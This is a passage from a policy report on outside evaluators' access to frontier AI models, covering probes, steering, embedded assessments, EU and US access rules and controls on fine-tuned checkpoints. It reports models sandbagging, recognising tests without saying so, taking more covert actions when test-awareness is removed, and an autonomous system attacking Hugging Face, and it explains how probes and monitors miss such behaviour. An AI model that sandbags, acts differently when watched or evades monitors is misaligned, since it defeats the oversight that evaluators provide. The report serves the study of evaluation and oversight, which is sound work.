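Fitting on the server discloses much less about the model. But the developer then sees the labels and the purpose of the test, and the institute has to trust that the program ran as written on the right model. Mistakes are also harder to notice. If the labels are shifted by one row, the institute may see only a low AUROC and conclude that the model doesn't represent the property.

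A mean-difference probe allows a compromise, because the server has to return only two averages, 16,384 numbers in total, and then one score for each new prompt. The server would need to enforce a minimum group size, because the average over one prompt is that prompt's activations. It would also have to limit overlap between groups, since anyone with the averages over 100 prompts and over 99 of the same prompts can work out the activations for the remaining prompt. With those two rules, this seems a sensible starting point for a closed model, and the developer could return individual activations to evaluators who show they need them.

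### NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

Researchers already do most of this remotely on open models. NNsight is free software for writing experiments on a model's internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a US service that runs those experiments on large models. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, Northeastern University developed NDIF in partnership with the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois.

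A researcher writes an ordinary program that specifies an internal value, such as the output of layer 16, and what to do with it. NNsight first records these instructions as a list of linked operations, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call an intervention graph, then sends the list to the server. The server performs each operation when the model's calculation reaches the right point, and returns only the values that the program marked for saving. The researcher's computer holds an outline of the model, with the shapes of the weight arrays but not their values.

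Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include sample programs for the system that patch activations, train a rank-4 LoRA adapter on one layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and train a linear probe on the 405-billion-parameter version. The adapter is trained and kept on the server until the job ends, when the researcher receives it. Another sample program requests gradients with respect to activations from the remote service. But NDIF's *nnsight* manual for the version released in November 2026 demonstrates gradients only on a model on the user's own machine, so anyone planning such an experiment should check that the live service still returns them.

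Running experiments on the server also saves time. An activation-patching experiment on a 70-billion-parameter model took 2.4 seconds through NDIF and 2.0 seconds on the researchers' own hardware, but loading the model on that hardware first took 44 seconds. NDIF also patched activations much faster than Petals, an earlier system that sends activations to the user's computer and takes them back after the user changes them. However, NDIF ran requests one after another, and the typical waiting time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, up to the 100 that the researchers simulated.

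NDIF is free to researchers and educators who have a US affiliation or collaborator. Its *Get Started* page lists Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models among those it hosts. The software is available worldwide, so a developer could install it on its own servers. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that NDIF gives no access to closed models, but they consider it technically feasible for companies to adopt the approach.

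They are probably right about the engineering. They note that Anthropic already had an internal tool called Garçon in 2021 that let its researchers inspect and alter large models on a remote cluster. Garçon accepted arbitrary code, which made it unsafe for several users to share one copy of a model. An intervention graph is easier to police, because a server can examine the list of operations and reject it before running anything.

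Keeping the weights secret is harder. NDIF blocks direct access to the weights and gives users a copy to work with, which keeps one person's experiment from damaging another's. But its models' weights are already public, so NDIF has little reason to stop users from reconstructing them from saved values. A developer with a closed model would also have to limit which operations users can request and how much they can save.

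### Evidence from open and closed models

Working as outsiders, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied whether the open model Llama-3.3-70B internally distinguishes tests from real use, a capability known as evaluation awareness. They built mean-difference probes from six sets of contrasting prompts at each of the 80 layers, 480 in total, and kept the best layer for each set.

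For their main experiments, they chose a probe built from simple contrasting pairs. Each pair asked the model whether it knew it was being evaluated, with the answer "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. On a benchmark of prompts from testing and deployment, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length alone and 0.598 for the number of special characters. The researchers picked the layers using the same benchmark, so 0.816 is probably a little high, though luck in choosing among 80 layers is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the probe and these baselines.

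Nguyen and colleagues then ran the probe on four sets of prompts that researchers use to study deception. It classified every prompt in an insider-trading set as test-like, along with 94 per cent of a sandbagging set, 81 per cent of a role-playing set and 37 per cent of a set of short, realistic situations. They suggest that current safety tests already look artificial to models. That may be true, but the probe could also be reacting to format. Prompts that it classified as tests tended to have more structure, and it misclassified some real users' maths questions as tests because they resembled benchmark problems. The comparisons with length and special characters rule out only the simplest versions of this explanation.

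Their steering results were weak. They instructed the model to do badly on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking, which cut its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. Steering with the probes recovered less than 5 per cent of the lost accuracy, whereas adding a short passage about being in deployment to the prompt recovered 83 per cent.

They also steered with single features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into patterns with readable labels. The best feature recovered 25 per cent of the lost accuracy, but this brought accuracy to only about 26 per cent, and guessing among the four options would give 25. A feature for Japanese emoticons did almost as well. The steering may only have disrupted the choice of wrong answers, and the researchers suspect that it may merely have added noise.

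The AI Security Institute's *Why we're working on white box control* describes probe tests for sandbagging itself. The institute, also an outside evaluator, used open models too. When it instructed Llama-3.1-8B to underperform on simple tasks, probes for deception detected the sandbagging extremely well, while an automated monitor that read only the model's outputs struggled. Both methods did worse on the larger Llama-3.3-70B, even with simple tasks. On a multi-stage coding task, the probe had trouble telling sandbagging from honest mistakes, which were more frequent because the task was harder. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the weaker results are discouraging because frontier models are larger and evaluators give them harder tasks. In the sandbagging audit by Taylor and colleagues, probes also beat output-only methods but raised false alarms over harmless quirks such as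 double negatives.

The main result on a closed frontier model comes from its developer, Anthropic, in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's safety testing. Anthropic ran automated audits in which the model interacted with simulated users in invented scenarios, and removed transcripts where the scenario openly mentioned testing. It then applied an activation verbaliser, a tool that describes activations in words, to the model's activations just before each reply. Anthropic graded these descriptions for signs that the model took the scenario for a test, and separately graded what the model wrote.

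Signs of evaluation awareness appeared in 7.6 per cent of turns. They were only in the activations in 6.5 per cent, only in the text in 0.8 per cent, and in both in 0.3 per cent. A further 9.4 per cent of turns had ambiguous signs, and 83.0 per cent had none. In one example, Claude Mythos Preview refused to help buy highly enriched uranium and reasoned about nuclear proliferation as if the danger were real, while the verbaliser's output described the conversation as a safety evaluation.

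These figures count turns, and many conversations have several. Anthropic found some unverbalised awareness in about 29 per cent of conversations. The 6.5 and 0.8 per cent figures also leave out turns that belong to both groups. In all, the model mentioned being tested in 1.1 per cent of turns, and the verbaliser detected awareness in only about a quarter of those. This may be partly because the tool read the activations before the reply, and the model may have reached the idea while writing. Even so, the true rate of unverbalised awareness could well be higher than 6.5 per cent.

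It could also be lower if the verbaliser describes ordinary situations as tests. Anthropic checked this on about 2,700 turns of its staff's coding work with the model, and the verbaliser flagged only seven. So false alarms seem rare in routine work, though Anthropic notes they might be more common in high-stakes conversations like those in the audits. A mean-difference probe Anthropic built for the same purpose was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

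Anthropic also steered an early version of the model by subtracting directions for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with users' attempts at misuse. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Steering with random directions, as a control, generally had less effect. This experiment is better evidence than a probe score that the internal pattern influences behaviour, but no outsider has the access to repeat it. Anthropic describes evaluation awareness in its later model, Claude Mythos 5, as significant and not always verbalised.

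### The case for activations and steerable endpoints

In May 2026 Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests frontier models for deception, and AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI developers, used Anthropic's figures to argue jointly for wider access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Evaluators can detect this recognition from the model's written reasoning only when the model mentions it. Safety training may teach models to stop mentioning it without removing the underlying representation, so evaluators need to see the activations.

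They make three requests. Evaluators should receive activations by default wherever there is reason to suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness, even if the model seldom mentions being tested. A developer that steers its own model to reduce evaluation awareness should give outside evaluators a steerable endpoint, which lets them query the model with the same steering applied. More generally, outside evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well. They don't explicitly request gradients, but the last request would cover them if the developer's own tests used them.

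The main behavioural evidence that evaluation awareness can distort a test comes from a joint experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI on OpenAI's model o3. When the researchers removed remarks about being tested from o3's reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. This evidence is strong, but the researchers edited text and used no activations, so it more directly supports letting evaluators edit the model's reasoning than giving them white-box access.

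The case for access to activations depends on whether the available tools can interpret them, and probes may not do so reliably. A probe may detect a correlate of the property rather than the property itself. Nguyen and colleagues' probe, for example, may have detected the format of benchmark questions. A probe may also work on its training data but fail on new data, as the AI Security Institute found when it moved to a larger model and a more complex task.

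Poor labels are a deeper problem, because a probe can only learn the distinction its labels make. Nobody can look up whether a model interpreted a prompt as a test. Nguyen and colleagues labelled examples by a yes or no answer in the prompt, and the AI Security Institute labelled them by whether it had told the model to underperform. A model that underperforms without being told to may have quite different activations, so a probe could score well on every labelled example and still miss it.

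Even an accurate probe can produce mostly false flags if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model sandbags on 10 of 1,000 answers, and the probe catches 80 per cent of sandbagged answers but wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. It will flag 8 sandbagged answers and about 50 honest ones, so about six in seven flags will be false.

These objections are good reasons not to treat a probe that flags nothing as proof of safety, but weak reasons to deny access, since evaluators need access to find out whether a probe works. With activations and a hosted training job, the institute could fine-tune a copy of the model to underperform on command, as Taylor and colleagues' red team did, and see whether its probe detects the change. It could then steer the original model and check whether its answers improve. If the probe fails on a copy known to sandbag, the institute has learned not to rely on it.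 If it succeeds, a flag on the original model is a good reason to investigate further. Apollo Research and AVERI are right to want activations for this purpose, although the evidence so far supports using them to decide what to investigate rather than to conclude that a model is safe.

Their request for steerable endpoints needs more detail. If the developer supplies the steering direction and a switch to turn it on, an evaluator who sees no effect can't tell whether evaluation awareness wasn't influencing the model or the direction was poor. The evaluator should be able to set the strength, run random directions for comparison and, ideally, submit its own directions. Strength matters because Anthropic found that its model's outputs began to degrade much above the level it used. The equal-access rule also wouldn't require a developer to offer steering if it had never steered its own model.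 Outside evaluators would then depend on the separate request for activations, which would let them find a direction but not test what it does.

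## The access evaluators have received and the access that rules require

Outside evaluators have wanted to fine-tune closed models for years, but published accounts of pre-release tests hardly ever describe them doing so. In most accounts the testers could only prompt the model, though some could prompt a version without refusals or read the model's private reasoning. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside the companies, on terms that mostly don't mention training. The European Union has the strongest rules on access, which probably allow its officials to demand hosted fine-tuning, although the term "fine-tuning" doesn't appear in the regulation.

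### Tests before release

In 2023 OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. The team tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. OpenAI reported in the GPT-4 system card, its account of the model's safety testing, that the team could not fine-tune the model and never had the released version. The early versions failed at the task, but OpenAI acknowledged that fine-tuning them for it might have changed the result.

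The UK's AI Security Institute published its request for fine-tuning access in October 2024. The request shows what the institute considers necessary for a good test, but not whether any developer agreed to provide it.

At that time, outside testers could not always see a model's reasoning. Apollo Research tested o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, without access to that reasoning, according to OpenAI's system card. It had to ask o1 for summaries, which OpenAI warned might not be faithful to the reasoning. OpenAI has since let several organisations read the reasoning directly. Its testers in hacking and biology have also tried models with and without safety mitigations.

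OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. Of the eight companies the institute compared in its next edition, five reported some outside testing.

| Company and model | Deepest access reported | Longest continuous access before release |
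|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model; safety filters off | Over 2 weeks, up to 3 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompting with safety filters off | Over 3 weeks, up to 5 |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Helpful-only or base model | Over 5 weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model | Not given |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early snapshots of the model | Not given |

(A base model has not yet had the training that turns it into an assistant.) The institute found no mention of outside testing by Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

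None of the five companies listed fine-tuning, activations or gradients. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai stated the highest level of technical access they had given anyone, so the omission is fairly good evidence that none of their testers could train the model. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which described the snapshots it shared without stating a maximum. The UK institute tested both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it probably did not get the fine-tuning it had asked for, at least from OpenAI.

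Training access would have been of limited use to GPT-5's testers because they had three weeks at most, and finding good settings for a fine-tuning run can take weeks.

In 2026 METR tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with access to its raw reasoning and to a version without refusals. The testers to whom OpenAI gave the most access had roughly the same access a year earlier. Neither kind of access involves training the model.

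Less is public about the US government's tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported OpenAI's promise to give the institute early access to its next frontier model. In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that covered major new models before and after release. These announcements don't specify whether the institute could train the models or access their internals. CAISI later tested GPT-5's safeguards and its abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, but the public record doesn't show whether CAISI could do more than prompt the model. Government institutes may also have received access that they can't discuss, so a lack of public evidence is a weaker sign of limited access for them than for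 METR, which publishes accounts of what it could and couldn't do.

Apollo Research's work on OpenAI's fine-tuning service is a partial exception. Apollo Research red-teamed the service, looking for weaknesses as an attacker would, before OpenAI opened it to customers. This presumably involved running training jobs on a closed model. However, testing whether customers could abuse fine-tuning doesn't measure what a new model can do before its release. The work does suggest that OpenAI can arrange such access for an outsider when it wants the results.

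### Evaluators inside the companies

In an embedded assessment, an evaluator's staff work inside the developer for weeks or months and use some of its internal systems. The idea gained support in September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A model may also do damage inside the company long before release. Some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and an outsider can't discover those procedures by prompting or fine-tuning.

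Anthropic promised embedded evaluators first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It can't veto METR's reports, but can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, including customer data and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

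These terms describe METR's standing in the company rather than the operations it can run, so they don't establish whether it can start a training job. METR can probably do some of what this would require, because Anthropic's researchers read activations and steer models in their safety testing, and tools that matched theirs would let METR do the same. But tools that match only "roughly" could differ a lot, and the only way to be sure is for METR to report which operations it could use.

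OpenAI's programme is easier to assess because its terms are more specific. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of what OpenAI agreed with them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* report additional terms.

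| Assessor | Task | Access in the published terms | Training or gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Not specified |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sampling from checkpoints; transcripts from training and tests; monitoring records | None listed |
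| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and records; tools and compute for independent tests | Not specified |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw reasoning, transcripts, selected tests and safety documents | None listed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Help monitor and debug training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Internals, but gradients and training not specified |

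METR's arrangement with OpenAI is the clearest case of an evaluator being able to sample from models and see records but not train the models. METR can set its own priorities, run elicitation experiments, and query successive checkpoints from the same training run. By comparing checkpoints, it can find out when a behaviour appeared, which is more than it could learn from the finished model alone. But the checkpoints reflect only the training OpenAI did, so METR can't use them to learn what a different training run would bring out, which is usually the reason to fine-tune.

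Apollo Research has more scope to investigate, with a team of six spending four months on four claims. One claim is that strong tests don't elicit subversion, meaning covert attempts to undermine OpenAI's control over its models. Fine-tuning would be a natural way to challenge that claim, and OpenAI has promised "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing". Apollo and OpenAI will have to work out whether these include a training job.

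Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more access as the work proceeds, and it will publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If Transluce asks to fine-tune a model, the public should therefore learn how OpenAI responded. However, the agreement prevents Transluce from publishing results for models that OpenAI uses only internally.

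Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting AI models, has the deepest access to the models' internals. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, though Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If he is right, access to internals has gone mainly to a supplier, and the assessors whose job is to inform the public have less.

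Critics complained more about limited access to people and records than about missing training tools. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's earlier principles for outside assessors included time to fix problems before the findings are published.

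### Whether embedding replaces a remote service

A developer that already has outside evaluators working in its offices might reasonably ask why it should also build a remote training service for outsiders. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by a group that includes several people who had earlier argued for wider remote access, holds that embedding allows deeper and more flexible assessments under stronger security controls. The added flexibility could be considerable. For example, an evaluator might want to fine-tune a model with a penalty on certain activations. No service like Tinker supports this, but the developer's own training software probably does, or could after small changes. An embedded researcher could use that software on a company laptop, and the developer would not have to decide months in advance which operations to offer over a network.

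An embedded team with truly equal access would therefore have little use for a remote service during its stay. But OpenAI's assessors don't have equal access, and the published terms don't promise any of them a training job. An embedded team may currently be able to do less training than a paying customer of Thinking Machines Lab can do on an open model.

Scale is the more lasting problem. Anthropic has taken in six people from METR, and Apollo Research is sending six to OpenAI. A university group with one toxicologist who can write 500 expert examples and a good grader could run a useful hosted job in a week, but it can't send her to San Francisco for four months. A government institute could afford to send people, but it may not want a company to vet them, as OpenAI does with Transluce's staff, or to decide when their access ends. It also has to test new models after the pilot is over.

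Evaluators can also compare companies' models more easily from outside. An evaluator could run the same training file through four developers' hosted services, as long as it knew how their adapters and settings differed. If it embedded staff at each company instead, it would need four teams under four confidentiality agreements. Apollo Research has argued that outside specialists in scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals, can pool scarce expertise and apply it across several developers, but only if outside assessment becomes the norm rather than an arrangement with a single cooperative company.

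Keeping an evaluator's data secret is not a strong reason to choose remote access, because the training file ends up on the developer's servers either way.

Embedded assessment and a hosted service suit different questions. GovAI recommends that embedded assessors start with the monitoring of internal AI agents, those agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. An evaluator learns about the first two mainly from systems, documents and staff. NPR mentions another good example, METR's recent report on how much AI has sped up Anthropic's model development, which fine-tuning could not have established. A hosted service is better for measuring, repeatedly and across developers, how well a model performs after further training. A company that prepares a safe training tool for embedded assessors will also have done part of the engineering for a remote version.

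Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A hosted service could fail for the same reasons. Rules on access matter because developers have so far been free to choose what to offer in both cases.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) describes in detail how a developer can meet this duty. Signing it is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. Three parts of its third appendix are relevant to fine-tuning.

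Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods in their evaluations, to avoid underestimating a model and to reduce the risk of sandbagging. Its examples of such methods include "conducting fine-tuning and prompt engineering". Because these are only examples, a signatory doesn't have to fine-tune in every evaluation, but it must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario it is testing. If the scenario is a criminal with stolen weights and a library of specialist texts, an evaluation without any fine-tuning would fall short, because the criminal could fine-tune the model on those texts.

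This duty falls on the developer and applies to the evaluations themselves, whoever conducts them. Under Appendix 3.4, the teams that conduct them must have adequate access, including, "as appropriate", access to activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought, as well as to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations. They should also have enough computing power, engineering support and time. Under the appendix, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. OpenAI gave GPT-5's outside testers three weeks, or 15 business days, which is too little by that measure, although GPT-5 came out within a month of the Code's publication.

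This list of access omits fine-tuning, even though it includes gradients, which most developers would be more reluctant to share. The EU AI Office's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing the risk, and "including" as introducing a non-exhaustive list that is "the minimum required by the term referred to". So a team must get gradients whenever its evaluation needs them, and may also be entitled to access that the list omits. Since the access must be adequate for evaluations under all of Appendix 3, a team that has to fine-tune to satisfy Appendix 3.2 should be able to do so.

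Appendix 3.5 extends those rules from in-house teams to outsiders. Signatories must have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model, and must give the evaluators "adequate access, information, time, and other resources" in line with Appendix 3.4. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, sound information security and an agreement to protect confidential material. The glossary defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer.

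A developer does not need outside evaluators if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model it has already assessed. It can also go without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Suppose a signatory appoints the institute from the earlier example to test whether its model could help someone with a hazardous laboratory procedure. The institute asks to fine-tune the model on 1,000 worked diagnoses, because a well-funded thief could do the same. It has a good case because the scenario includes fine-tuning, Appendix 3.2 requires evaluations to match the attacker, and Appendix 3.5 provides that outside evaluators conduct evaluations under the same appendix. The signatory could reply that the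 institute doesn't need to fine-tune the model because its own staff already have, but the outside evaluation is supposed to be in addition to the internal one, and an outsider who accepts the internal training result has not checked it.

The developer has better arguments for refusing fine-tuning access if the institute's scenario is a customer who can only type prompts. Fine-tuning might still help to rule out sandbagging, but the developer could argue that a helpful-only model is enough. It could also cite security, since Appendix 3.4 says developers should consider the risks of deeper access and take suitable precautions, and Appendix 3.5 allows for background checks on people who might obtain access to unreleased weights. These are conditions on access more than grounds for refusing it, and a hosted fine-tuning job meets them more easily than downloading the weights.

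The Code's main weakness is that the developer is the first to judge what access is necessary. In a joint paper, Apollo Research and AVERI propose that governments publish guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art access under Appendix 3.5. The minimum would be access to raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with reduced mitigations, relevant tools and activations. Evaluators could then ask for fine-tuning without first proving that a particular scenario requires it.

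### The Commission's power to demand access

The AI Act allows the European Commission, without relying on the Code, to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts, to request access for this purpose, and to fine a provider that doesn't grant it. ("Provider" is the Act's term for a developer that puts a model on the EU market.) *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out how these requests work.

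Under Article 2, the Commission must issue a decision that specifies the technical means, tools, components, conditions and deadline. It may add minimum requirements for speed and capacity. The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and the article gives a broad list of what it may include:

- use of the model through an API, meaning an interface for programs, or from inside the company
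- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model"
- "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", with the express addition that access is not limited to these

The provider must also remove technical or other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to disable logging.

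The list does not mention fine-tuning. The clause on system state is a poor basis for requesting it, because that clause fits steering and activation patching, which happen while the model answers, whereas a training job takes place outside any conversation. The Commission could request the weights and train the model on its own computers, but that would not be hosted training.

The reference to employees is a much better basis. Every frontier developer has employees who train models, and the Commission can ask for the access they have. A provider could object that access to a model covers only what already exists, whereas fine-tuning creates a new checkpoint, and that the Regulation doesn't oblige it to build a service. That objection would be serious if the provider had no training tool that an outsider could safely use, but weak if its researchers start fine-tuning jobs every day from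 a standard program, because the Commission would only be asking to use that program too.

Proportionality, which the European Commission gives as one reason for the detailed rules, also favours hosted fine-tuning. If the Commission may request the weights, it should also be able to request a service that reveals far less. A provider that receives a request for its weights may prefer to offer hosted fine-tuning instead.

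The Regulation probably covers hosted training, though it is too new for courts to have settled the point. The access the Commission gets will depend heavily on how it words its decision. For the laboratory test, it could require the provider to offer, within three weeks, unfiltered supervised fine-tuning of a named model version, with ten jobs of up to 1,000 examples each, adapters of rank 256 on every layer, and enough capacity to answer 10,000 questions a day. If the Commission asked only for "access through an API", the provider could comply by only letting it send prompts.

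Only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use this power, so METR, a university or the UK institute can't invoke it for their own tests. The Commission can choose experts through a public call, from a standing list, or directly from the scientific panel that advises it under the AI Act. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but the embedded evaluators who know OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems best all have recent agreements with one or both companies. The rule doesn't exclude them automatically. However, the provider may object to an expert, and a recent contract with a competitor would be an obvious ground for doing so.

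### Equal to whose access?

Several of these arrangements are based on access parity, the idea that an outside evaluator should be able to do what insiders can do. However, people measure parity against different insiders.

The equal-access rule from Apollo Research and AVERI covers only the kinds of access that the developer's own evaluations relied on. Anthropic's terms for METR refer to the tools available to Anthropic's risk teams, whether or not a particular evaluation used them. The Regulation is the broadest because it refers to employees in general.

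A developer's safety team might have the same fine-tuning tools as its product engineers but test the latest model for biological risk only by prompting it. Parity with that test would let an outside evaluator only prompt the model, whereas parity with the safety team's tools would also allow fine-tuning. The Commission could request fine-tuning access too, even if only the product engineers had the tools for it.

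Measuring parity by past evaluations also gives developers an incentive to test less thoroughly, because doing so limits the access they must give outsiders. Apollo Research and AVERI reduce this problem by asking for fine-tuning as a minimum, regardless of how the developer tests. The Code's elicitation rules also help, because they push developers towards fine-tuning in their own evaluations, and parity would then extend this to outsiders. Where neither safeguard applies, an evaluator should ask for parity with what the developer's staff are able to do, rather than with what they did in past evaluations.

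### AEF-1 and US state laws

Outside the EU, evaluators have mostly had to rely on voluntary standards and disclosure laws. One such standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI. Readers can then judge how much those conditions limited the findings, and other evaluators can use the comparison with AEF-1 when they negotiate. But AEF-1 gives evaluators no legal rights, and an evaluator can evidently report under it without training access, since the terms of Transluce's pilot don't include training.

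California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. The framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't specify how much access those third parties must have. A developer can therefore comply even if its testers can only prompt the model.

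New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. These duties don't entitle an evaluator to run a training job.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors will need to see a good deal of internal evidence, but an audit requirement does not by itself oblige developers to provide hosted training. An auditor could use job records and interviews to check that a developer ran the fine-tuning tests described in its framework,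 without fine-tuning a model or finding out whether a better training run would have changed the result.

These laws could still support training access indirectly, because California requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a developer promised in its framework to let outside evaluators fine-tune each new model before release, it would be legally required to do so.

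## Controls on fine-tuned checkpoints

When a developer runs an external evaluator's training job, it ends up storing a new model. The developer's safety tests covered only the original. The fine-tuned checkpoint may have stopped refusing harmful requests or gained a dangerous skill, and at first nobody knows the extent of either change.

Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training and make it refuse less. A helpful-only model has few refusals to lose, so if the job starts from one, the new hazard is mostly the skill the job teaches. Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous skills by removing certain material from its original training data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this safeguard on open protein models and reported in October 2026 that the filtering was effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Protein models are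 very different from chatbots, but an institute that trains a filtered language model on expert examples might likewise restore some of what the developer left out.

### The RUSI access and risk matrix

For the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rated the security risks of the different kinds of access that evaluators might receive. They drew on published research, reported incidents and the views of 39 experts, and Google supported the project. These are their ratings for the four kinds of access that matter most for a tuned checkpoint:

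| Risk | Prompting | Reading internals | Changing the model, including fine-tuning | Tools and connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium | None given |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | None given | None given |
| Manipulation of the model | None given | None given | High | None given |
| Bypassing safety measures | High | Medium | High | Medium |
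| Use for real-world harm ("weaponisation") | Medium | Medium | High | None given |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | None given |
| Stolen logins | Medium | Medium | Medium | None given |
| Access that outlasts its purpose | Medium | None given | High | High |

A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without this kind of access, not that the attack is likely. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. Even so, changing the model gets more high ratings than any other kind of access in the matrix.

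That column covers everything from a hosted job to editing the weights directly, and a hosted job should be rated lower for manipulation and theft. Manipulation is a serious risk mainly because a change to a shared model affects everyone who uses it afterwards. A tuned checkpoint is separate, so the public model doesn't change unless the developer mixes the two up. The theft rating is based on the risk of someone stealing weights with the safety training already removed, which is much harder if the weights never leave the developer's servers. The high ratings for safety bypass, weaponisation and lasting access still apply, because an intruder only has to reach the checkpoint and query it.

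### Controls from upload to deletion

Developers and evaluators can reduce these risks at every stage from a checkpoint's creation to its deletion, but each control limits the evaluation in some way.

| Control | Risk it reduces | Cost to the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the training data | Training on harmful material | Blocks the evaluator's own data unless it has an exemption |
| Approving each job | An evaluator drifting beyond the agreed test | Delay whenever a result calls for another job |
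| Storage without export | Theft or leaks from the evaluator's computers | Only operations that the developer supports |
| Named users | Shared logins and untraceable questions | Outside specialists can't help at short notice |
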